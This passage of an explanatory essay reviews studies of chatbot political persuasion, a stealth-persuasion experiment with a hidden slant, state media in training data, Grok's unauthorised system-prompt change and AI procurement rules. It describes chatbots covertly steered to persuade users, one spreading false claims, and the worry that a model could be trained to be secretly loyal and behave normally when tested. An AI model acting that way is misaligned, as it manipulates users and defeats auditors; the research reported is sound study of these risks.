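Evidence can at least narrow the four views' disagreements on several questions. How far do chatbots change people's political views in ordinary use, and who decides what the models say? Do the algorithms that rank feeds change attitudes? If everyone uses the same few models, do writing and ideas become more alike, and do people lose some of their own judgement? Could a loss of shared knowledge or free debate become permanent, and would the proposed remedies loosen or tighten control over information? Persuasion comes first because much of the fear of concentrated power, and much of the hope for better-informed voters, depends on chatbots being able to change minds.

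### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In most experiments on the subject, researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe the largest set of these experiments. They recruited 76,977 UK adults, who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Each person rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 12 points towards its side, and Grok-3 moved people 9 points.

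Part of the effect came from the conversation itself. A 200-word message from the same kind of model moved people by 6 or 7 points, and conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

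Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose modestly with a model's size, by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. A steep rise would have given the few companies that can afford the largest models an advantage that nobody else could match. Post-training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

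The researchers also did their own post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point persuasive effect of open-source models, and made a small model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A minor party or a foreign agency could therefore build a persuasive chatbot cheaply but, unlike a company with a billion users, would still have to find an audience.

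Instructions also made a difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the listener's own moral values were less persuasive than those told only to persuade. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average, so this study is among those that find little benefit from tailoring a message.

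Of 466,769 claims the chatbots made, 81% were broadly accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% accuracy to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to have been a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than the source of the persuasion. If so, a company could make its chatbot perfectly accurate and still use it to persuade people by choosing which facts it mentions.

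Combining the best model, instructions, personal information and post-training shifted political views by an estimated 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. Its first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. One issue was whether immigrants who are in the country illegally should be allowed to pay in-state college tuition. Chatbots raised support for this by 20 percentage points, while a short video from a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Chatbots that argued against a $15 minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for an advertisement. The advertisement figure comes from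 an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, because a technical fault had blanked the video in this experiment.

Claude was the most persuasive model on both issues. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17 points to 13 when it was instructed to emphasise facts, so the *Science* result may not hold for every model.

The absolute numbers call for caution, because even a video lasting a minute at most produced a gain of 13.5 points, while the field experiments that the sceptics cite found no average effect on people's choice of candidate. Opinions about a single policy are easier to move than a choice between two parties, but the setting also matters, because paid participants watch the whole video and answer questions immediately afterwards. The comparison between chatbot and advertisement is more informative, since both had a captive audience. The chatbot was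 between one and a half and about two and a half times as persuasive.

### Candidates and votes

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

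The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Before the 2025 elections there, people were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot had supported that candidate rather than the rival, compared with 2 to 3 points in the United States. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits on the 100-point scale. Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump already, and knew much less about the drugs proposal.

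In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in the models' knowledge. The accuracy ratings should be treated with some caution, because an AI model produced them and sometimes marked claims down for being subjective or one-sided, not only for being wrong. For example, it scored a defence of Trump's school choice policy at 20 out of 100, partly for leaving out critics' views, and scored praise of Harris's honesty at zero, partly for being subjective.

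Lin and colleagues' estimate that about a third of the American shift lasted is uncertain because it rests on a correlation. They contacted participants again more than a month later and compared each person's change of preference at that point with the same person's change straight after the conversation. Random assignment makes the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups alike, but people who moved a lot may still differ in other ways from people who moved a little.

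When Lin and colleagues compared the randomly assigned groups directly, the difference in preference was about a quarter of its original size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The groups still differed clearly in their intention to vote for Harris, but not in their intention to vote for Trump. They argue that a direct comparison easily misses an effect that has mostly faded. In their simulations, it detected a lasting effect in 41% of scenarios, while their preferred method did so in 85%. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a quarter to a third of the original effect remains in the month after one conversation, though it is quite uncertain whether the change in preference lasted at all.

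Two referees raised other objections in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the study's working title. One pointed out that a two-point shift might only mean that a committed supporter had moved from 100 to 98. The other thought that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot might be unusually open to its arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put some on their guard.

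David Rand, a senior author on both December papers, told Scientific American that the results contradict the common belief that political minds are extremely hard to change. The results do count against the strongest version of the sceptics' case, since most people who heard out a good argument did not simply resist it. But the experiments paid people to take part, so they do not test the sceptics' other claim, that few people will hear out such an argument.

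### From opinions to actions

A person can agree with a cause and do nothing about it. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, pig farming and the voting system. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

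A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). It also raised donations slightly. Participants in the first study gave the organisation an extra 8 pence on average, from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, adding 16 points, compared with 24 for a chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies.

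Fifteen and eight data points are few for a correlation, and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. But in the petition study, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did, which suggests why the two effects might differ. A chatbot might fill a council's public hearing on a rent cap with tenants without changing anyone's mind about the cap, and opinion polls would not show this.

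Signing a petition takes very little effort, and these participants, too, were paid to take part. The researchers conclude that getting people into the conversation may be the main obstacle to influencing behaviour this way.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a slanted chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, using two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring over their preferences from their usual chatbot, and spent four weeks getting used to the new one. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

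For eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September 2026, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The assistant argued against the policy with users who supported it and for it with users who opposed it. It was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also did, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

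Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into everyday questions about money and work. An AI company might also plausibly promote it. A non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Even so, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page. By the end, 40% of the group had still seen no mention, although everyone was earning $4 for each week in which they held ten conversations.

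The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with the range of plausible values in brackets. A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out people's answers are, which lets readers compare studies that use different scales. For the last row, Velez and colleagues treated a question about payments of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot, and counted neutral answers as votes against.

| Change towards the chatbot's side | Hidden, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
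|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In an imagined ballot | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the hidden effect, which was so small that it may have been zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks also detected no effect, and no sign that one was growing over time.

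The rarity of arguments explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 SD even on people who received at least one argument for the assigned side. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The models were capable of persuasion, since in a separate test a direct conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. A passing remark to someone asking about a household budget is apparently a weak form of argument. The sentences that named the policy came to 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

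Users with the slanted assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased or say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their use during the study did not measurably fall, perhaps because they were being paid. A company that slanted its assistant more heavily would risk losing more customers. It might also lose some of its influence, since DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that people were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was politically biased.

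### From one percentage point to an electorate

One percentage point among a chatbot's users is much less than one point in an election. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum on a rent cap, and a company secretly has its chatbot argue for the cap. Assume that a quarter of voters use a chatbot every day, close to the 24% of American adults in Pew's survey, and that hidden persuasion works as well on rent caps as it did on basic income. The number of votes gained is then

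votes gained = 1,000,000 × *d* × *m* × *o* × *e*

where *d* is the share of voters who use a chatbot daily (0.25), *m* is the share of those who use this company's chatbot, *o* is the share of its users who would otherwise vote against the cap, and *e* is the effect on each group of opponents, from the last row of the table above (0.01, with a range from −0.016 to 0.037).

| Whom the company can win over | Votes gained | Plausible range |
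|---|---|---|
| All 250,000 daily users (*m* = 1, *o* = 1) | 2,500 | −4,000 to 9,250 |
| Half of them, because the rest use other chatbots (*m* = 0.5, *o* = 1) | 1,250 | −2,000 to 4,625 |
| Only the opponents of the cap among that half (*m* = 0.5, *o* = 0.5) | 625 | −1,000 to about 2,300 |

The last row is the most realistic, because the company gains nothing from people who would have voted for the cap anyway. The figure there is 0.06% of the vote. Each convert also takes a vote from the other side, so the lead changes by 1,250 votes. That could reverse a very close result but would be too small to notice in any other. The negative figures mean the experiment doesn't rule out a small backlash.

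These ranges account only for chance variation among the participants, not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. The true figure might be lower because tenants and landlords have firmer views on rent caps than most people have on basic income, or because researchers would not be prompting real users to discuss the economy. It might be higher because people who use chatbots less than daily would also hear the arguments, and because people who changed their minds might persuade their neighbours.

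The result changes a great deal if voters bring up the referendum themselves. In the May 2026 survey of American voters, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Suppose 15% of the million voters did so, *m* and *o* stayed the same, and each opponent had one openly persuasive conversation with the 21-point effect from the experiment. The company would gain about 7,900 votes, or 2,600 if a third of the effect lasted until polling day. But anyone could see that such a chatbot was campaigning, and rivals, journalists and regulators could respond.

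### What the experiment did not test

The hidden instruction added arguments to conversations. A company could instead have its chatbot omit facts, such as the fact that some owners withdraw flats from the market under a rent cap. Users can't easily notice a missing fact. Velez and colleagues came close to testing omission in a pilot before the main experiment. They paid the same participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half the participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and to steer web searches towards favourable studies. The other half got a balanced account.

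The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations (SD), five times the effect of the eight-week experiment. People became less likely to agree that heavy use harms the young or that scientists consider social media harmful, the points the assistant had played down. The overall effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was close to zero after nine. The pilot was not preregistered (the researchers had not published their analysis plan beforehand), and it mixed omission with active argument. The results still suggest that a hidden slant can be fairly effective at changing attitudes once people are discussing the subject.

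Companies can also influence which subjects people discuss. The news story and suggested conversations nearly doubled the share of users who encountered basic income in three weeks. Every group received them, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing the topics changed anyone's opinions. It does show that a company can easily give its chatbot more chances to discuss a political subject, and can do so less conspicuously than Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa in May 2025.

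A company might slant its chatbot the same way on many issues at once. A user whose views all shifted slightly left, or all slightly right, on housing, taxes, policing and schools might switch parties, even if each shift was too small to measure. Nobody has tested this. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would also be easier to detect, because auditors could look for it in answers on many subjects.

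Years of use could change views more than eight weeks does, depending on how quickly people forget. Suppose each eight-week period adds 0.034 SD, and a fraction *s* of the accumulated effect survives to the end of the next period. The total approaches 0.034/(1 − *s*). In the social media pilot, about a sixth of the effect survived for nine weeks, which would give a limit of 0.04 SD, barely more than the effect of the first period. If nine-tenths survived, the limit would be 0.34 SD, about the same as the effect of one open conversation. Regular reminders might slow the forgetting, and people might come to trust a familiar assistant more. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the experiment to see whether the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

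The most important gap concerns people who ask a chatbot for political advice. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who have such conversations is higher, because one person can have many conversations. At the September rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections two or three times a year. That rate was probably higher than usual because the midterms were near, but one discussion at the right moment may be enough to affect a vote.

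People who raise politics are often the most engaged, and Velez and colleagues expect them to be the hardest to persuade. People who ask how to vote on an unfamiliar ballot measure may have no firm opinion and a reason to listen, so they could be easier to persuade. They also start the conversation themselves, which removes the obstacle that made the hidden campaign fail. The experiments with paid participants may be a fair guide to how far a slanted answer could sway them, although most tested chatbots that argued openly rather than ones that appeared to give neutral advice.

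## Who decides what AI models say?

If a chatbot can persuade people who ask it how to vote, it matters who can slant its answers. Many people have some influence over those answers, including some outside the company that runs the chatbot.

### Where an answer can be steered

The table follows an answer about rent caps from a model's training text to the web pages the model looks up when the renter asks.

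| Where | Who controls it | How visible a change is |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of text | Anyone who publishes a lot, such as a government or a news organisation | People can read the text but can't easily trace its effect on a model |
| Data selection | The developer | Almost invisible, because companies rarely reveal their training data |
| Post-training | The developer | Outsiders see only that answers have changed, unless the developer explains why |
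| System prompt | The operator | Hidden, unless the operator publishes it or somebody leaks it |
| Search sources | The company that runs the search, and publishers who write for it | Users can open the links but can't see which pages the software passed over |

Publishers affect the supply of AI training text by withholding their work as well as by releasing it. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), note that state-owned news outlets often make their articles free to read, while the *New York Times* and others are suing to stop AI companies from using theirs. Developers looking for cheap text may therefore collect more from governments seeking an audience than from newspapers that need to be paid. Developers can correct this imbalance when they select their data, but outsiders rarely learn whether they have.

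Some developers publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, that set out the rules they try to teach their models in post-training. A user who gets a one-sided answer can point to the rule it breaks. But the documents only describe what the developer says it intended, so readers can't tell from them how well the training worked or whether the developer also trained the model to do something it left out.

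An operator can change a system prompt for every user within minutes, without retraining the model. Search results can also change an answer quickly, because the chatbot may read a page published that morning. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has warned that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and write for search engines, often to get false claims into AI models. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes her warning in its account of the *Nature* study.

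### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues studied whether a government could influence AI models that it does not regulate. They focused on China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers articles to print. The team had already identified 530,694 newspaper articles based on these texts, and they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas and carries officially approved news.

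In the first of six studies, they searched for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. Of its roughly 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) overlapped extensively in wording with the state articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on which one was mentioned. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web.

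Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary of the study by one researcher's university, repeats the finding that state-scripted news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. But that figure includes copies of state articles anywhere on the web and only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers looked for copies of both, the ratio was still large, at 12 to 1.

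Unlike CulturaX, the training data of commercial models is not public, so the second study tested whether those models had memorised state material. The researchers chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of this material, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it could supply the rest almost exactly. Versions of GPT and Claude did so for 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so the models had probably seen the state articles in training.

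The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese text, and trained one copy further on scripted Chinese news, another on other state-controlled Chinese news from the same dates and on the same topics, and another on general Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other documents had a similar but weaker effect.

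Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original Llama model answered that it was, and so did the copy trained on 64,000 general web documents. The copy trained on 64,000 state-scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. Commercial models would probably change less, because Llama was trained on the state-scripted articles near the end of its training, and later training data tends to have more influence than earlier data.

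For the fourth study, the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, which had been translated so that they could not tell which language each had come from. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75% of the time. On other questions the figure was 53%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers then tested more chatbots, using AI models as judges, and found that the language of the question made a bigger difference in larger models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5, and in 88% for Claude Opus, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

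The fifth study found the same pattern with real people's questions about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 of them put to ChatGPT and 130 posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers also examined a sample of political requests made to ChatGPT in Chinese. Half were for writing, such as a school essay or a work document. A student's essay could therefore include wording that came from the government, with no sign of its source.

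The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Such a country probably supplies much of the text in its language, so control of its press should visibly affect models' answers. Where the press was less free, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or the local ones were slightly less favourable.

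This last result is only a correlation. Language could matter for reasons other than state control of the media. For example, people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control best explains all six together. The Llama experiment is their strongest evidence, because scripted articles had more effect than other news about the same subjects.

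The size of the slant in commercial models is less clear. When a judge finds the Chinese answer more favourable 88% of the time, the two answers may differ as much as praise and criticism, or they may be nearly identical. The comparison also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, since English-language text has its own biases.

Waight and colleagues tested most of these commercial models between late 2023 and early 2025. For a companion website, they repeated the memorisation test and the language comparisons with models that were current when the paper came out. The new models completed state phrases far more often than the old ones, and every one still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom was associated with more favourable answers in the local language, with a correlation of −0.89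 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far, since the Chinese government wrote its articles for people to read. Now that the effect is known, governments have a reason to publish with AI models in mind. Developers could hide the difference between answers in different languages, perhaps by translating each question into English first. Chinese users would then get whatever slant the English text contains, which governments could still try to influence.

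### Grok and South Africa

The best-known case of a changed system prompt involves Grok, which xAI runs on Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, it did so for several hours in answers to unrelated questions. Users complained about these answers.

Two days later, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that an employee made the change at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's code review. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies and values. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and to publish Grok's system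 prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). If both explanations are true, xAI's controls were weak enough to allow two unauthorised changes in about three months. Outsiders can't confirm either explanation because only xAI has the records.

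In February 2024, Google was embarrassed by a different political slant in Gemini. It stopped the model from generating images of people after users shared historically inaccurate pictures, some of them offensive, and said the software sometimes overcompensated for diversity.

### Would anyone notice a subtler change?

In both cases, a single answer or picture was enough to show that something had gone wrong. If Grok had made its claims only to people who asked about South Africa, many of them might have assumed it was answering normally. These cases also can't show how many other changes went unnoticed.

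An auditor who compares many answers can detect much smaller changes than a user can. Suppose that 50% of a chatbot's answers about rent caps lean towards tenants, and an update raises the share to *p*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an auditor needs roughly this many answers from each version:

*n* = 7.84 × [0.25 + *p*(1 − *p*)] / (*p* − 0.5)²

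| Share leaning towards tenants after the update | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

Software can cheaply ask a chatbot thousands of questions, so an auditor could detect a shift of five percentage points in its answers. But the auditor would have to choose the right subject and have saved answers from before the shift. If the chatbot tailored its answers to what it remembered about each user, a test account might not receive the slant that some real users would.

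Proving that somebody intended the shift would be harder still, since any update changes some answers by accident. Published system prompts help, because anyone can see a suspicious new line. But a slant that a company added in post-training would not appear in them, and readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Researchers also worry that a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to its maker and to behave normally whenever anyone tested it.

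Ordinary users would probably not be much help in detecting a mild slant. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, people who used the slanted assistant were only slightly more likely than others to call their assistant biased. An employee who knows about a slant may be more likely to expose it than anyone outside the company.

### What governments require

China's government openly tells companies which political values their chatbots must uphold. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires them to "adhere to the core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national and personal virtues. It also bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not systems that companies or universities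 use only for research.

Other documents turn these duties into tests. Under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, companies must assess the safety of a service and submit the results when they register it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it limits unacceptable training data to 5% and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The standard is officially a recommendation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that published a translation, says it is unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies are competing so fiercely.

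The government's influence also extends to data selection. A draft standard on training data, which CSET has also translated, lists content that violates socialist core values first among the main risks. Chinese models may therefore learn from filtered text before post-training begins. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions. They did not separate the effects of data, post-training and regulation.

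The US government has used its power as a customer to influence what AI models say. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. A company can meet the last condition by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt.

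The order's one example of an ideology that models must not favour is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The term usually refers to efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination, but Trump's order describes it as a "destructive" ideology that distorts the truth. According to a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, DEI is too vague a term, and it is unclear whether a model could break the rules by criticising Trump. The order does list ideas that it counts as DEI, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. But it doesn't explain how a model can discuss those ideas without favouring them, so officials have a lot of discretion.

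The budget director's memo to agencies is worded more neutrally. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies may ask a supplier about its training, system prompts and content filters, and about any changes made by a reseller or to comply with another government's rules. The answers would help an agency discover whether a model had been adapted to Chinese law. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts.

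The order is still in force, although agencies apply it differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a contract clause based on the principles. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the clause, including the "unbiased AI principles". The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking has yet to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's alert.

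GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments, and suppliers now need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo in which the department calls compliance mandatory and gives officials sample contract language.

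The Chinese rules are much broader than the American ones. They apply to every chatbot offered to the public and require support for a particular political system. A government with rules like these can make the same demand of every company at once, whereas Montesinos had to bargain with each television owner in Peru. The American order applies only to what the government buys, so a company can refuse the terms and still sell to everyone else. In the order, Trump also says that officials should be slow to regulate how models on the private market work.

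Government contracts could still influence what AI models tell the public. A company might give ordinary users the model it prepared for federal agencies, to save the cost of maintaining two. It might also avoid answers that could annoy officials who can suspend its contract at any time. Neither the order nor the contract terms require companies to do either, and both would be hard to detect because a cautious company would have no reason to announce them.

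### Owners and their rivals

Some companies control both a model and a platform where people see its answers. Musk's companies run Grok and X, Google runs Gemini and the leading search engine, and Meta can put its assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If one of these companies slanted its model, the slanted answers could reach people on services they already use. A rival with a better chatbot might struggle to reach the same people.

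The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI strengthens firms that were already dominant. Companies like Google, Meta and Microsoft have the data, computing power, staff and customers that large models require. New firms often depend on such companies for money. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic, so there may be fewer independent owners than brands. AI Now thinks people should worry less about whether ChatGPT is useful and more about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

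This is good evidence that a few companies could gain epistemic control, but not that they agree on how to use it. An investor does not necessarily decide what a model says, and Google competes with Anthropic while owning part of it. AI Now also describes the companies' power as vulnerable, citing the US court rulings that Google held illegal monopolies. Courts and the need to keep customers limit what even a company with a large market share can do.

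Open-weight models also limit any one owner's control over what AI models say. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, though not the training data or code. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer cannot secretly change that copy. If every large company slanted its chatbot against rent caps, a tenants' union could offer its members an open-weight model running on a system prompt the union wrote.

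But the union would also get any slant that the developer had trained into the model. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights. Of the nine recent models compared for the *Nature* paper's companion website, its V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China in both Chinese and English. People who use it to avoid American companies' influence may be exposed to more influence from the Chinese government. They can retrain it, as Hackenburg and colleagues retrained open models to make them more persuasive, but other people can also retrain it to add a different slant.

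Competition works best against a slant that only one company adds, because users can compare its chatbot with others. It helps less when every company has trained its models on the same text or must obey the same government. Waight and colleagues found similar patterns in models from two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. A student in Uzbekistan who asked both companies' chatbots in Uzbek about the government might get matching answers and reasonably but wrongly treat them as independent.

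## Do ranking algorithms change political attitudes?

The owner of a social media platform can influence what people read by changing the order in which posts appear. Sahoo believes that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections. To test how much these algorithms matter, researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of real users since 2020 and checked whether their politics changed.

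### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code for its main feed. The software gathers posts from accounts the user follows and adds some from strangers. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

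Here *p*₁ is the probability of one reaction, such as a like, and *w*₁ is the weight the company gives that reaction. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies, and a like has a weight of 1. The model gives the renter a 10% chance of liking the tenant's eviction video and a 4% chance of replying to it. For the landlord's post, the chances are 20% and 1%.

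| Weight of a reply | Tenant's video | Landlord's post | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30 | Tenant's video |
| 2 | 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.18 | 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.22 | Landlord's post |

The order reverses when the weight of a reply drops below about 3.3. An engineer might lower that weight only to reduce arguments on the platform.

Weights can also be negative. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, Twitter's 2023 system gave a weight of about −369 to a report and +75 to a reply that the post's author engaged with. A 0.1% chance of a report therefore cancelled out almost a 0.5% chance of such a reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms change their weights often, so these numbers may not have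 lasted long.

Ranking posts by predicted reactions can favour divisive ones. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked Twitter users how each tweet made them feel about their own political side and the other side. Tweets the algorithm picked made people feel better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. But a reaction to one tweet may not last, so researchers also needed to change people's feeds for longer to see whether their attitudes changed.

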